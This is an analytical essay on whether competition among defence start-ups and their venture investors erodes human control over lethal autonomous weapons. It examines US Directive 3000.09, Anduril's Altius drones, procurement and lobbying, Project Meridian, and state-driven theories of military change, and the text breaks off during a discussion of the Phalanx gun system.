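# Does commercial competition push militaries toward less human control over lethal force?

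## What human control means, how weapons are bought, and what is in dispute

Human control over lethal force is the part people play in choosing a target, approving an attack and stopping it. Armed forces have been automating parts of that work for decades. More recently, a group of young companies has begun selling cheap drones and the software that runs them. They compete on speed, cost and how much the drones can do without a pilot.

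Scholars, campaigners and officials disagree about whether competition among companies reduces human control over lethal force. On the seller-driven account, it does so by changing what armed forces ask for and the rules they write. On the state-driven account, human control falls because of threats, battlefield experience and government choices, and companies respond to these.

### Three kinds of weapon

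Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American policy better known as Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, as arguably an early example.

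An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon. It selects and attacks targets by itself, but its operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Such weapons suit defence against salvos of incoming missiles, which leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, and time the shot. It may also have terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last stretch to a target a person has picked, even if the radio link fails. According to Just Security, operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, flew it by hand for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive.

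Under the directive, the operator must select the targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether an operator selected those targets.

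Whether a weapon counts as autonomous matters to buyers and sellers because it determines how much scrutiny the weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so a drone that could pick its own targets can be exempt if the military doesn't intend to use that capability.

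### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, though many readers think it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that human judgment does not require manual control. In a second paper, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously." On that reading, an officer could meet the standard by concluding that a stretch of sea holds only enemy warships and then launching a weapon that will choose among them.

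In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example that a defence against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than an attack drone over a crowded city. At United Nations talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

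Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, objects that the directive never explains what level is appropriate or who decides, and that it forbids no autonomous weapon outright. The text supports both points, but it does set some requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else break off or request more operator input. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching functions off. A Senate committee's June 2026 draft would go further. Liang reported that it would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it.

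### Four places where control can shrink

The Altius is a drone made by Anduril, an American arms company founded in 2017. It launches from a tube and unfolds its wings. Armed versions, known as loitering munitions, can circle while they wait for a target and then dive into it. Human control over such weapons can shrink through changes in what the weapon can do, what the buyer's requirement asks for, what doctrine and policy permit, and what crews do in practice.

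Anduril has made large claims about what its Altius drone can do. When it introduced the armed versions in October 2022, it said the Altius had demonstrated target recognition and "autonomous coordinated strike," according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024) reported that crews can program the drone before takeoff to find and strike a target with no remote pilot. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, said in the same report that the drone can "look for targets, identify targets and fly into those targets."

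A requirement is the official statement of what a new weapon must be able to do, and the military buys weapons to meet it. If an army asks for a drone that can complete its attack under heavy radio jamming, it is asking for less human control over the last part of the flight, even if the word "autonomy" doesn't appear in the requirement. Outsiders know little about what the first customers for Anduril's armed Altius drone wanted. In Breaking Defense's *Meet Anduril’s new loitering munitions* (2022), Chris Brose, Anduril's strategy chief, spoke of a "handful of very specific missions" but declined to name them.

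Doctrine is the written guidance on how forces fight, including how they choose and approve targets. Doctrine and policy can limit a weapon to much less autonomy than its software allows. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop," which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, described stricter control, with the operator making the final decision on each target. Anduril gave a similar account to TWZ for *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), saying that a person orders the strike once the system has identified a target, and the onboard software then carries it out. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous.

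So the same aircraft may be capable of autonomous operation but restricted by rule to semi-autonomous use. If the limit is set by procedure or software settings, a force could lift it without buying a new drone. The evidence for the limit is thin because it comes largely from the seller, and Just Security warns that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. In the same Michigan Public report, Luckey describes a drone that finds and hits targets alone, and Schimpf says the aim is "not about taking humans out of the loop." Both statements may be accurate, but they also appeal to different audiences.

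Human control can weaken in practice without any change in the rules. In a 2022 US Army trial, a single operator controlled a swarm from four waves of seven Altius drones, TWZ reported. An operator in that position can approve every strike while giving each one very little thought. The Lieber Institute relays accounts from Gaza that Israeli personnel spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. If those accounts are right, a person approved every attack, but the approval often meant little. It is harder to establish which tasks Ukrainian crews left to the Altius. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that they had so much trouble with crashes, missed targets and Russian jamming that they largely stopped using it, though Anduril says Ukraine still flies it.

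Commercial competition plainly affects weapon design, since companies design what they sell. The dispute is over whether it also affects military requirements, doctrine and the habits of crews.

### From military need to fielded weapon

An American purchase formally begins with a need. Under Directive 3000.09, the combatant commanders, the senior officers who command US forces in a region or for a particular function, identify needs that autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons might meet and submit them through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Companies can take part at this stage by talking to commanders and showing them working machines. Brose told Breaking Defense that contact with customers had made it clear that a more capable loitering munition was "desperately needed." That may well have been true, but he also had a commercial interest in saying so.

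The chairman then assesses the requirement, including the key performance parameters, the few measures that matter most. This is probably a company's best chance to influence it. If a product already exists, officials may judge what is possible by its features and write the requirement around them. Customers also influence what companies develop. An Anduril official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* said the company put significant resources into combat-drone software in 2023 after hearing what the Air Force and other customers were discussing.

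Companies also lobby over how the government awards contracts. Steve Blank, a defence innovation specialist at Stanford, told Garfinkle that "Congress is coin-operated." In *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Schimpf (2023) asked for "bake-offs" between working products instead of evaluations on paper, followed immediately by a meaningful production contract. The case for this is strong, because testing real hardware exposes empty promises. But it also favours firms that already have a product, and with it whatever degree of autonomy they chose to build in.

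The government has formal authority during development and testing. The service that wants the weapon writes the doctrine and training, tests the hardware and software under realistic conditions, and has lawyers check that the weapon complies with the law of war. Autonomous weapons go through two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The company supplies the software and often its own test results. According to TWZ, Anduril reported direct hits on all six missions when it tested the larger Altius-700M in Utah in September 2023, apparently with an unnamed customer in mind.

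The seller's role continues after fielding, when the weapon enters operational use. Software changes after delivery, and the directive requires new testing when it does. The seller can also influence when a weapon is fielded. Schimpf told Garfinkle that he asks customers whether they want a product as it is or would rather wait another year, and that they almost always take what is ready.

The Pentagon is reorganizing the offices that run this process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). In September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a buying system that moves more slowly than the technology. By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines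 for firming up the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Newer weapons companies differ from older ones in who pays for development, and when. The government often pays a traditional contractor to develop what it has specified, under contracts that cover the contractor's costs, so the contractor risks little of its own money and has little reason to build what nobody has ordered. Anduril's founders wanted to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*. Their money came from venture capitalists, who back young companies expecting most to fail and a few to grow very fast. Garfinkle reported that Anduril had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025 and expects $4.3 billion in 2026, but that it is far from profitable, depends on a handful of contracts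 and is building factories that could take decades to pay off. A company in that position needs governments to want what it has already made. The contrast has limits, since Anduril also takes contracts to develop what the armed services have described, and the traditional firms have lobbied Washington for far longer.

### The causal question and its four tests

Weapons could become more autonomous, and companies could profit from this, without the companies having caused it. The question is whether human control would be greater if the same governments faced the same threats but bought from companies that competed less, or competed on other things, such as how reliably a weapon recognises civilians or how well one operator can follow what it is doing. Competition might change what drones can do without changing doctrine, so the answer can differ between the two.

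Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to be indirect. One test is whether a product or sales campaign came before the military's request, which would support the seller-driven account, or after it, which would support the state-driven account. The order is often unclear. Anduril bought the maker of the Altius in March 2021 and then began exploring an armed version. By October 2022, it had spent a year working on that version with government customers, as Breaking Defense reported. The company and its customers seem to have shaped the need for an armed Altius together.

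A second kind of evidence is the reasons officials gave in memos, requirements and testimony when they made a choice. These deserve some skepticism, because an official who has been persuaded by a company's pitch will still cite the enemy. Some recorded reasons also fit either account. For example, a command that exists because buying lags behind technology could be a response to China's technology or to the products of American start-ups.

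Comparing militaries that buy the same drone helps separate the buyer's influence on human control from that of the product and its seller. Janes reported that Taiwan asked for 291 armed Altius drones and has received the first batch, and that Britain bought others for Ukraine. A US soldier operated the larger version in a 2026 exercise, Roaten reported in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (2026). If such buyers set different rules for the same drone, the rules come from the buyers, but if they all loosen their rules after it arrives, the product and its seller become a more likely cause. This comparison is difficult because armed forces rarely publish the rules by which crews approve a strike.

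The remaining test is to look at militaries that have no such companies to buy from. If they give weapons as much control over lethal force, at about the same time, then commercial competition cannot be a necessary cause, though it might still speed up the loss of human control elsewhere. This comparison is also imperfect, because a state with no start-ups of its own may be reacting to weapons that another country's start-ups built.

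## The case that competing sellers drive the change

Elke Schwarz, a scholar at Queen Mary University of London, makes the fullest case for the seller-driven account in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025). She argues that venture capitalists, because of how they make money, need armed forces to buy faster and take more risks, that they and their companies have pushed for both, and that the push is changing how militaries think about war. Her subject is wider than human control over lethal force, and she says little about who approves a strike.

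### Why the investors need fast growth

A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, insurers, foundations and rich individuals to buy stakes in young companies. It takes an annual fee of 2–3% of the portfolio's value. It usually has to sell its stakes within ten to twelve years, either to a bigger company or through the stock market, and it keeps 20–30% of the gains. The few companies that grow very fast have to pay for all the others. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns.

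Suppose a fund puts equal sums into 100 companies and wants to triple its money. If six companies produce 60% of the returns, each of those six must pay back, on average, 30 times what the fund put in, or 50 times if the fund wants five times its money. A company that grows steadily and makes a decent profit does little to help the fund reach either target.

Start-ups also raise money in rounds 12 to 18 months apart, and investors expect the valuation to rise each time. This leads companies to put speed ahead of efficiency even when nobody knows whether the business will work, a method that the venture investor Reid Hoffman named "blitzscaling".

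Defence used to suit this method badly. Most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalise, according to two founders of DIUx, the office the Pentagon opened in 2015 to work with start-ups. A young company could therefore reach its next funding round before it had any revenue. Selling the company to a big contractor didn't pay well either. Schwarz cites a typical multiple of one or two for such sales, against 10 or 15 for a software company. The remaining option is a stock market listing, and a defence start-up may have to grow 50- or 100-fold to get one. To grow that much, it needs governments to buy far more from companies like it, and sooner.

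### From growth to the way forces think about war

In the next step of the argument, investors set out to change their customer. Schwarz describes lobbying, lawsuits, the hiring of former officials and seats on advisory boards, but she gives as much weight to persuasion. She borrows the idea of a "value gap" from Mark Howard, who studies venture capital, in which the seller convinces the customer that it lacks something, then offers to supply it.

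In defence, she finds three claims repeated across company statements, opinion pieces and investors' speeches. The first is that Pentagon purchasing is hopelessly slow. The second is that cheap drones and software will decide future wars, so the big contractors' ships, jets and tanks are the wrong weapons. The third is that war with China may be close. One team at Anduril uses the slogan "China 27" and disregards any weapon that would not be ready for such a war by 2027.

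Investors can profit from the fear of a war that never comes, because they may have sold their stakes before anyone learns that it isn't coming. Schwarz thinks belief and strategy are so mixed in this business that they are hard to separate, and she doesn't accuse investors of lying.

If China is as dangerous as the companies say, officials had reason enough to want autonomous drones, and the sales talk may have added little. The talk may explain much more if the companies have exaggerated the threat. Schwarz calls the case for an imminent Chinese threat unsubstantiated, but she supports this with a handful of citations, including articles in *Foreign Policy* and *Newsweek*. Someone who assesses the military balance differently could accept everything she says about venture capital and still reject her conclusion.

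She then looks for the investors' influence in what the Pentagon says and does. A 2022 Pentagon guide to prototypes recommends that programmes "fail fast, fail cheap". The Army's 10X Platoon experiment aimed for better decisions, made ten times faster. Replicator, announced in 2023, aimed to acquire thousands of cheap drones within 18 to 24 months, which suited both the investors' timetable and the start-ups' products. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, told an event held by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she added that nobody may break the law or the Constitution.

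Schwarz discusses killing only at the end of her argument. She warns that an army that prizes speed and tolerates failure may field AI that is not robust enough for war, and that civilians would suffer as a result. She also expects more surveillance abroad, and she is most alarmed that war, or at least readiness for it, is the surest way for a defence company to grow fast. She presents these as possible or likely effects.

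Extending this argument to human control requires assuming that a force trained to value speed will come to see a person's approval as a delay. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe an armed force that changed its rules for approving attacks because it saw approval that way.

Schwarz bases her argument on her interpretation of press reports, company statements, speeches and official documents. These are good evidence of what investors wanted and how officials talked, but weaker evidence of cause. Hicks may have borrowed the start-up motto because investors had persuaded her, because she was speaking to an audience of investors, or because she had reached the same view in some other way. Armies also have their own reasons for wanting to decide faster than their enemies. Schwarz accepts that defence might benefit from an overhaul and that some autonomy may bring an advantage in combat.

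### Autonomy as the feature that sells

Start-ups selling drones must give the military a reason to choose them over a rival or an older contractor. They stress price, range and reliability, but they also have reason to stress autonomy, because investors prize software over hardware and autonomy is the software a buyer can most easily see at work. Shield AI, an American maker of drones and the software that flies them, promises that its "AI pilots" will revolutionise battlefields.

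Cheap drones make autonomy more valuable. In a hypothetical example, an army buys 1,000 attritable drones, which are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. With one pilot per drone, the army needs 1,000 pilots. If the drones can fly and search by themselves and one supervisor watches 20, it needs only 50 people. But if all 20 drones find a target in the same minute, their supervisor has three seconds for each decision.

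| Drones per person | People needed for 1,000 drones | Seconds per decision if every drone finds a target in the same minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 2 | 500 | 30 |
| 5 | 200 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | 3 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.2 |

One supervisor might be able to handle 20 drones on a quiet day. If a careful decision takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can make two a minute, which is enough if each drone finds a target no more than once every ten minutes and the finds are evenly spread. But drones sent against a column of vehicles will tend to find targets at the same time, and 20 careful decisions would take ten minutes. Even at 20 seconds each, the pace that some accounts from Gaza describe, the supervisor would need nearly seven minutes, and the vehicles may have moved by then.

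The army can avoid the queue by having enough supervisors for the busiest minute. To guarantee 30 seconds for each decision, it needs one supervisor for every two drones, or 500 people, which gives up almost half the staff savings. It could also hold some drones back, let some targets escape, have supervisors approve whole groups of targets together, or let the software attack without a supervisor's approval.

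Human approval now limits how many attacks a given number of staff can carry out, so a company that removes that step has a selling point. A rival that keeps the approval step has to persuade the same customer to accept more staff or fewer attacks. This is probably the clearest link between competition and human control in the seller-driven account, because the product itself creates the pressure, even without lobbying.

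However, if a state factory built the 1,000 drones, the army would still have the same 50 supervisors and the same three seconds of attention. Companies may bring an army to that point sooner by making drones cheap, but an army that wanted large numbers would get there anyway. Companies can also sell software that discards poor matches, puts the most urgent decision first and shows the supervisor what each drone sees, so that the three seconds become thirty. Whether they invest in it depends on whether anyone pays for it. Some companies have also refused certain military uses of their products, so commercial motives don't always favor less human control.

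### Demonstrations that come before the request

In a military experiment, troops may try a machine and find uses for it before officials write down the need for it. Marijn Hoijtink, a scholar Schwarz draws on, calls this approach "prototype warfare" and describes it as acting fast, taking risks and adapting to failure. If the machine can pick its own targets, that ability may come to seem like a minimum requirement for new drones.

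Sellers can demonstrate their products most persuasively in war. Start-ups have taken AI-enabled drones to Ukraine to sell and develop them further, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is financing several drone companies there. Other emergencies can have a similar effect. Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and civilian agencies, told Reuters that it had begun 83 new customer engagements in the first three weeks of the Covid pandemic.

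Yet a customer who buys after a demonstration may have wanted a solution already. A drone crew that loses aircraft to jamming every day knows it has a problem, even if nobody has written a requirement, and the demonstration may only show that a solution exists. To judge whether the seller created the demand, we would need to know what crews and commanders were asking for before the company arrived. Schwarz doesn't examine that for any particular weapon.

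### Money and lobbying

Venture investment in defense technology has grown quickly, although published counts differ widely. In *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*, Garfinkle (2026) reported in November that venture capitalists had put a record amount into the sector that quarter. Two investors told her that the market resembled that of 2021 and warned about newcomers chasing signals instead of capabilities. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gives a much lower count of $14.6 billion for January to May 2026, compared with $9.6 billion for all of 2025. European defense start-ups had raised $7.4 billion by early October 2026, nearly three times as much as before, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026). That was 11.1% of all European venture investment.

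These figures must use different definitions. Schwarz gives $33 billion for American defence start-ups in 2022, up from $16 billion in 2019. By that count, $9.6 billion in 2025 would be a steep fall, but Tech Times treats it as a record. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) also describes a peak. The broader counts probably include many "dual-use" companies, which also sell to civilians, that the narrower ones leave out. Each count rises over the period it covers, but it would be a mistake to add the counts together or compare them with one another.

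The more investors put in, the more orders their companies must win to justify it. An analyst told Ruitenberg that the start-ups would have to prove in 2026 that they could turn funding into large-scale production. That gives them a strong motive to press governments to buy. But investors may also have been responding to governments that were already spending. World military expenditure reached a record $2.4 trillion in 2023, and Schwarz herself lists rising budgets and the war in Ukraine among the factors that attracted investors.

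Defence investors' spending on lobbying looks small. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Anduril and Shield AI, spent $1 million on it in 2023, the only such figure Schwarz gives for a defence investor. Uber, by comparison, spent an estimated $90 million a year before it went public. Some of Andreessen Horowitz's $1 million may have gone towards interests other than weapons, since most of these investors also back civilian companies. But lobbying figures leave out the dinners, trade fairs and policy papers through which, according to Schwarz, investors do much of their persuading.

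In June 2023 a group of 13 investors and companies, including Founders Fund, Palantir and Anduril, wrote to Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary. They asked him to modernise the department, align capital markets more closely with its goals, give technology companies better incentives to work with it, and set up a fund to support proven technologies until they win a contract. As Schwarz lists them, the four requests are about funding and procurement, and none concerns who selects a target or approves an attack.

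The Pentagon had already moved in their direction. In 2020, three years before the letter, it adopted a framework with a quicker route for buying software. It has also made much more use of "other transaction agreements", contracts that fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules and come with less oversight. Anduril and Palantir have both benefited from them. The Pentagon opened DIUx two years before Anduril existed, but Palantir and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, were pressing for change by then, so the timing doesn't rule out company influence. It does suggest that some officials wanted faster buying before the recent wave of investment.

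Faster buying can affect human control indirectly by leaving less time to test how a weapon behaves or to question how much autonomy it needs. A weapon bought under a contract that avoids the normal purchasing rules must still go through any reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

### Officials who join investors, and investors who advise officials

More than 50 former Pentagon officials work for venture capital firms, according to press reporting that Schwarz cites. They know which officials to contact and how budgets are made. They typically use their standing to ask for more spending on new technology in general, which helps every company in their firm's portfolio. A co-founder of DIUx now runs Shield Capital, a venture firm that invests in defence.

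After running Google, Schmidt became chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, in 2016, and later led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He also held military investments, including a stake in the software company Rebellion Defense. In its 2021 report, which mentions China 604 times, the commission urged government bodies, including the Pentagon, to adopt "more agile acquisition, budget and oversight processes". Schmidt therefore helped write official advice that suited companies like those he had invested in. But the advice concerned purchasing and AI in general, and officials were free to ignore it.

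Senator Elizabeth Warren has made a similar complaint about the Office of Strategic Capital, which helps defence companies get loans and private investment. She warned of conflicts between the office's public task and its leaders' financial interests.

The big contractors have hired former officials for decades, so the practice alone can't explain a recent fall in human control. But the kind of company doing the hiring has changed, and so has what it wants the Pentagon to buy. It is also hard to know who persuaded whom, because an official who already believes in autonomous weapons is more likely than a sceptical colleague to take a job with an investor who backs such weapons.

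### Project Meridian

Company founders now have a more direct way to influence strategy. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future war. Its leaders are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives. Both companies have large Pentagon contracts (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, helps run the study, which covers topics from underground fighting to the space between Earth and the Moon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*).

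Hegseth's memo asks the group to study future battlefields, identify the weapons American forces will need and propose how to start developing, testing and fielding them. This lets two people who sell weapons help define what the military needs early in the buying process. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) pointed out that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. Hegseth also said that Meridian is not meant to produce new policy documents. If that holds, Meridian is more likely to affect what the Pentagon buys than to change the wording of its rules on human judgment.

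Three watchdog groups sued on November 2: the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Public Citizen, and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. Federal law requires an advisory committee with outside members to have a charter, open its meetings and records to the public, and balance its membership. In their *Complaint* (2026), the groups say that Meridian had already met at least twice without satisfying those requirements, that several members besides Musk and Luckey have a financial stake in the findings, and that no member is there to raise the risks of relying on AI in war.

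According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR before the suit that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. The department didn't say whether Musk and Luckey were serving as temporary government employees or as contractors. Scott Amey of POGO rejects the department's description of the project. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), he says the department is presenting Meridian as "some kind of contractor-like service", which is not how the memo describes the committee's work.

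The study's findings are due on January 28, 2027, and the Pentagon plans a public presentation and a classified report. According to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, the three groups asked the court on November 16 to halt the study, order the Pentagon to keep all records, and stop the Pentagon from relying on the study's recommendations. No ruling had appeared by early December.

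Meridian is strong evidence that sellers have access, since few companies get to help define what their largest customer needs. But Hegseth created the study and chose its leaders, and Michael had said in December 2025 that he wanted "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs". A government that already wants more such companies will naturally ask their founders for advice. The study also began too late to explain any change in American weapons or rules before the autumn of 2026. It will be more useful as evidence once outsiders can compare its public recommendations with what the armed services later request. If it recommended drones that attack without a person's approval, and the services then issued a requirement for them that no commander had previously asked for, that would fit the seller-driven account very well.

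### Looking for a rule that a company changed

Schwarz describes two cases in which a company's lawsuit clearly changed how the military bought something. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for awarding billions of dollars in rocket-launch contracts without competition. It dropped the suit when the Air Force opened the bidding to competitors, and it has since won several military contracts. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army, arguing that the terms for a new intelligence system shut it out. The judge agreed, and Palantir later won the $823 million contract. In 2020, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Palantir told investors the victory was changing how the whole federal government buys.

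These disputes are much better evidence than a borrowed slogan, because the dates, the companies' demands and the military's responses are all public. But they were about who could compete to supply rockets and intelligence software, and they didn't change who selects a target, who approves an attack or who can stop one. Palantir also forced the Army to obey existing purchasing law rather than getting a new rule written.

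Motive and opportunity are easy to show, but neither Schwarz nor the groups suing over Meridian put forward a case that traces a weaker requirement for human control, or a looser rule on it, to a particular company.

A defender of the seller-driven account could fairly answer that this is the wrong kind of proof to demand. Schwarz describes a change of culture, and people who absorb a new idea of what a modern army looks like may never be able to say where they got it. Such influence wouldn't leave direct evidence, such as a letter from a company followed a month later by a rewritten rule. Military secrecy makes any evidence harder to find.

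Both points are reasonable, but they make the account hard to disprove. If influence leaves no trace in any single decision, a comparison with militaries that don't deal with these companies might still reveal it, but Schwarz concentrates on the United States and doesn't make one. Documents could settle individual cases. The most telling would be a series of dated drafts in which a requirement for an operator's approval disappears shortly after a company demonstrates a drone that doesn't need it.

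## The case that governments and the threats they face drive the change

Unlike an ordinary start-up, a maker of armed drones has few other customers to turn to if its government rejects its product. It can't sell to private buyers, and it needs the government's permission to sell abroad. At home, the government is usually its only customer, and it writes the requirements, runs the tests and can refuse to buy. On the state-driven account, companies can offer more autonomy, but human control falls only when a government decides that it should.

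### One large buyer

The US military has far more money than the investors who hope to influence it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that US defence appropriations came to roughly $1 trillion in 2026. Even on a broad count, venture capitalists invested less than $50 billion in defence technology in 2025.

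A product that meets no official requirement tends not to reach production. Acquisition Talk's *Leap to Disruptive Technologies* (2018) argues that American officials consider a new system only if evidence shows it outperforms the old one, so a cheaper machine with unclear advantages stays in the laboratory. Companies then lose interest, because they make their real profits in production. Chris Brose of Anduril, a seller, makes a similar complaint. According to The National Interest's review of his book, *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III*, he blames the Pentagon's budget process for letting the bureaucracy stifle innovation. Brose has an interest in exaggerating an obstacle he wants removed, but his complaint makes little sense unless the buyer holds most of the power.

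Governments also pay for many of the inventions that later seem to create their own demand. *Innovation Lost* (Turner and Wickert, 2016), a paper for the National Defense University, compares two periods of American weapons development. In the 1950s President Eisenhower chose a strategy of nuclear deterrence, and the missiles and submarines followed. In the 1970s stealth aircraft and precision weapons became part of a strategy only after engineers had proved that they worked. Yet DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the early stealth programmes. If the state paid to develop a product, the fact that it appeared before the military requested it is therefore only weak evidence that sellers drive the change.

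This argument is weaker for technology that civilians also buy. According to *Shining a Light on the Defense Department's Industrial Base Problems* (2024), the Pentagon began to acknowledge in 2014 that its own research was declining and that it needed technology from commercial companies. Bellais and Fiott, one of whom works for the aircraft maker Airbus, argue that commercial inventions are making it easier for new firms to enter the defence market and are disrupting the way weapons have traditionally been developed. An army can still refuse to buy a drone, but it has much less say over the design of the chips and AI models inside it.

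### What scholars say changes military doctrine

The political scientist Barry Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and argues that armed forces left to themselves keep to the doctrine they know. Political leaders usually leave them alone but intervene when a foreign threat grows. In the 1930s, for example, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to invest in fighter defences although many of its leaders preferred bombers. Because politicians rarely know enough to design a doctrine themselves, they rely on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who will work with them. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes this as a top-down theory in which civilians drive most of the change.

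Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, gives officers more credit, arguing that armies and navies can respond to changes in the strategic situation without waiting for politicians to force them. Senior officers form a picture of how the next war will be fought, then protect the careers of younger officers who are learning to fight that way. In the 1920s, for example, Rear Admiral William Moffett helped ensure that American naval pilots could rise to command. This kind of change is slow because the younger officers need years to reach the top.

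Under Posen's theory, rules on human control would loosen when danger rises and political leaders step in. Under Rosen's, they would loosen as officers who trained with drones take command. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026 could fit both theories, because a civilian created it and it could give drone specialists a route to four-star rank.

Posen and Rosen both explain military change without companies playing a part. But they looked for its causes among politicians and officers, so their theories can't show that companies don't matter. They also studied how militaries fight in general, which can change without any change in who approves an attack.

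Peter Dombrowski and Eugene Gholz treat companies mainly as suppliers to a customer that has already chosen its plans. For *Military Transformation and the Defense Industry after Next* (2003), Dombrowski, Gholz and Ross met more than 250 people in government, industry and universities and examined the US Navy's plan to link its ships, aircraft and commanders through data networks. They expected established defence suppliers to keep most of the information technology work because these firms already understood what the Navy valued, though some analysts expected commercial information technology firms to displace them. Richard Meinhart, reviewing Dombrowski and Gholz's 2006 book *Buying Military Transformation*, reports that the work did go largely to long-established firms.

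Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by how customers judge a product. When a military service wants more of what it already values, its existing suppliers have the advantage, but newcomers have a chance if it starts to value something else. Unmanned vehicles fell in between. The military had never bought many, so it had no settled idea of what made a good one, and the researchers thought start-ups might supply some of the new ideas.

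The general finding supports the state-driven account, but because of that exception it applies least well to drones. A customer that hasn't decided how to judge a drone may accept a seller's suggestion to judge it by its autonomy.

### Weapons that chose targets before the start-ups existed

In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and other navies realised how little time they would have to stop such an attack. If a missile skims the waves at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits. A gun that can hit the missile only in the last 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to stop it.

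The US Navy's answer was Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, 37 years before Anduril was founded. After a sailor switches it to automatic, its search radar detects approaching objects, and a computer uses their speed and course to identify which ones threaten the ship. A second radar tracks the chosen target, and the gun opens fire. The radar also tracks the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. When the target is destroyed or no longer dangerous, the system searches for another. A sailor can order it to hold fire, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

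Crews take risks whether or not they put a weapon in automatic mode. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* while its Phalanx was not in automatic mode, and 37 sailors died. In 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode on another American frigate fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship USS *Missouri* and hit the battleship.

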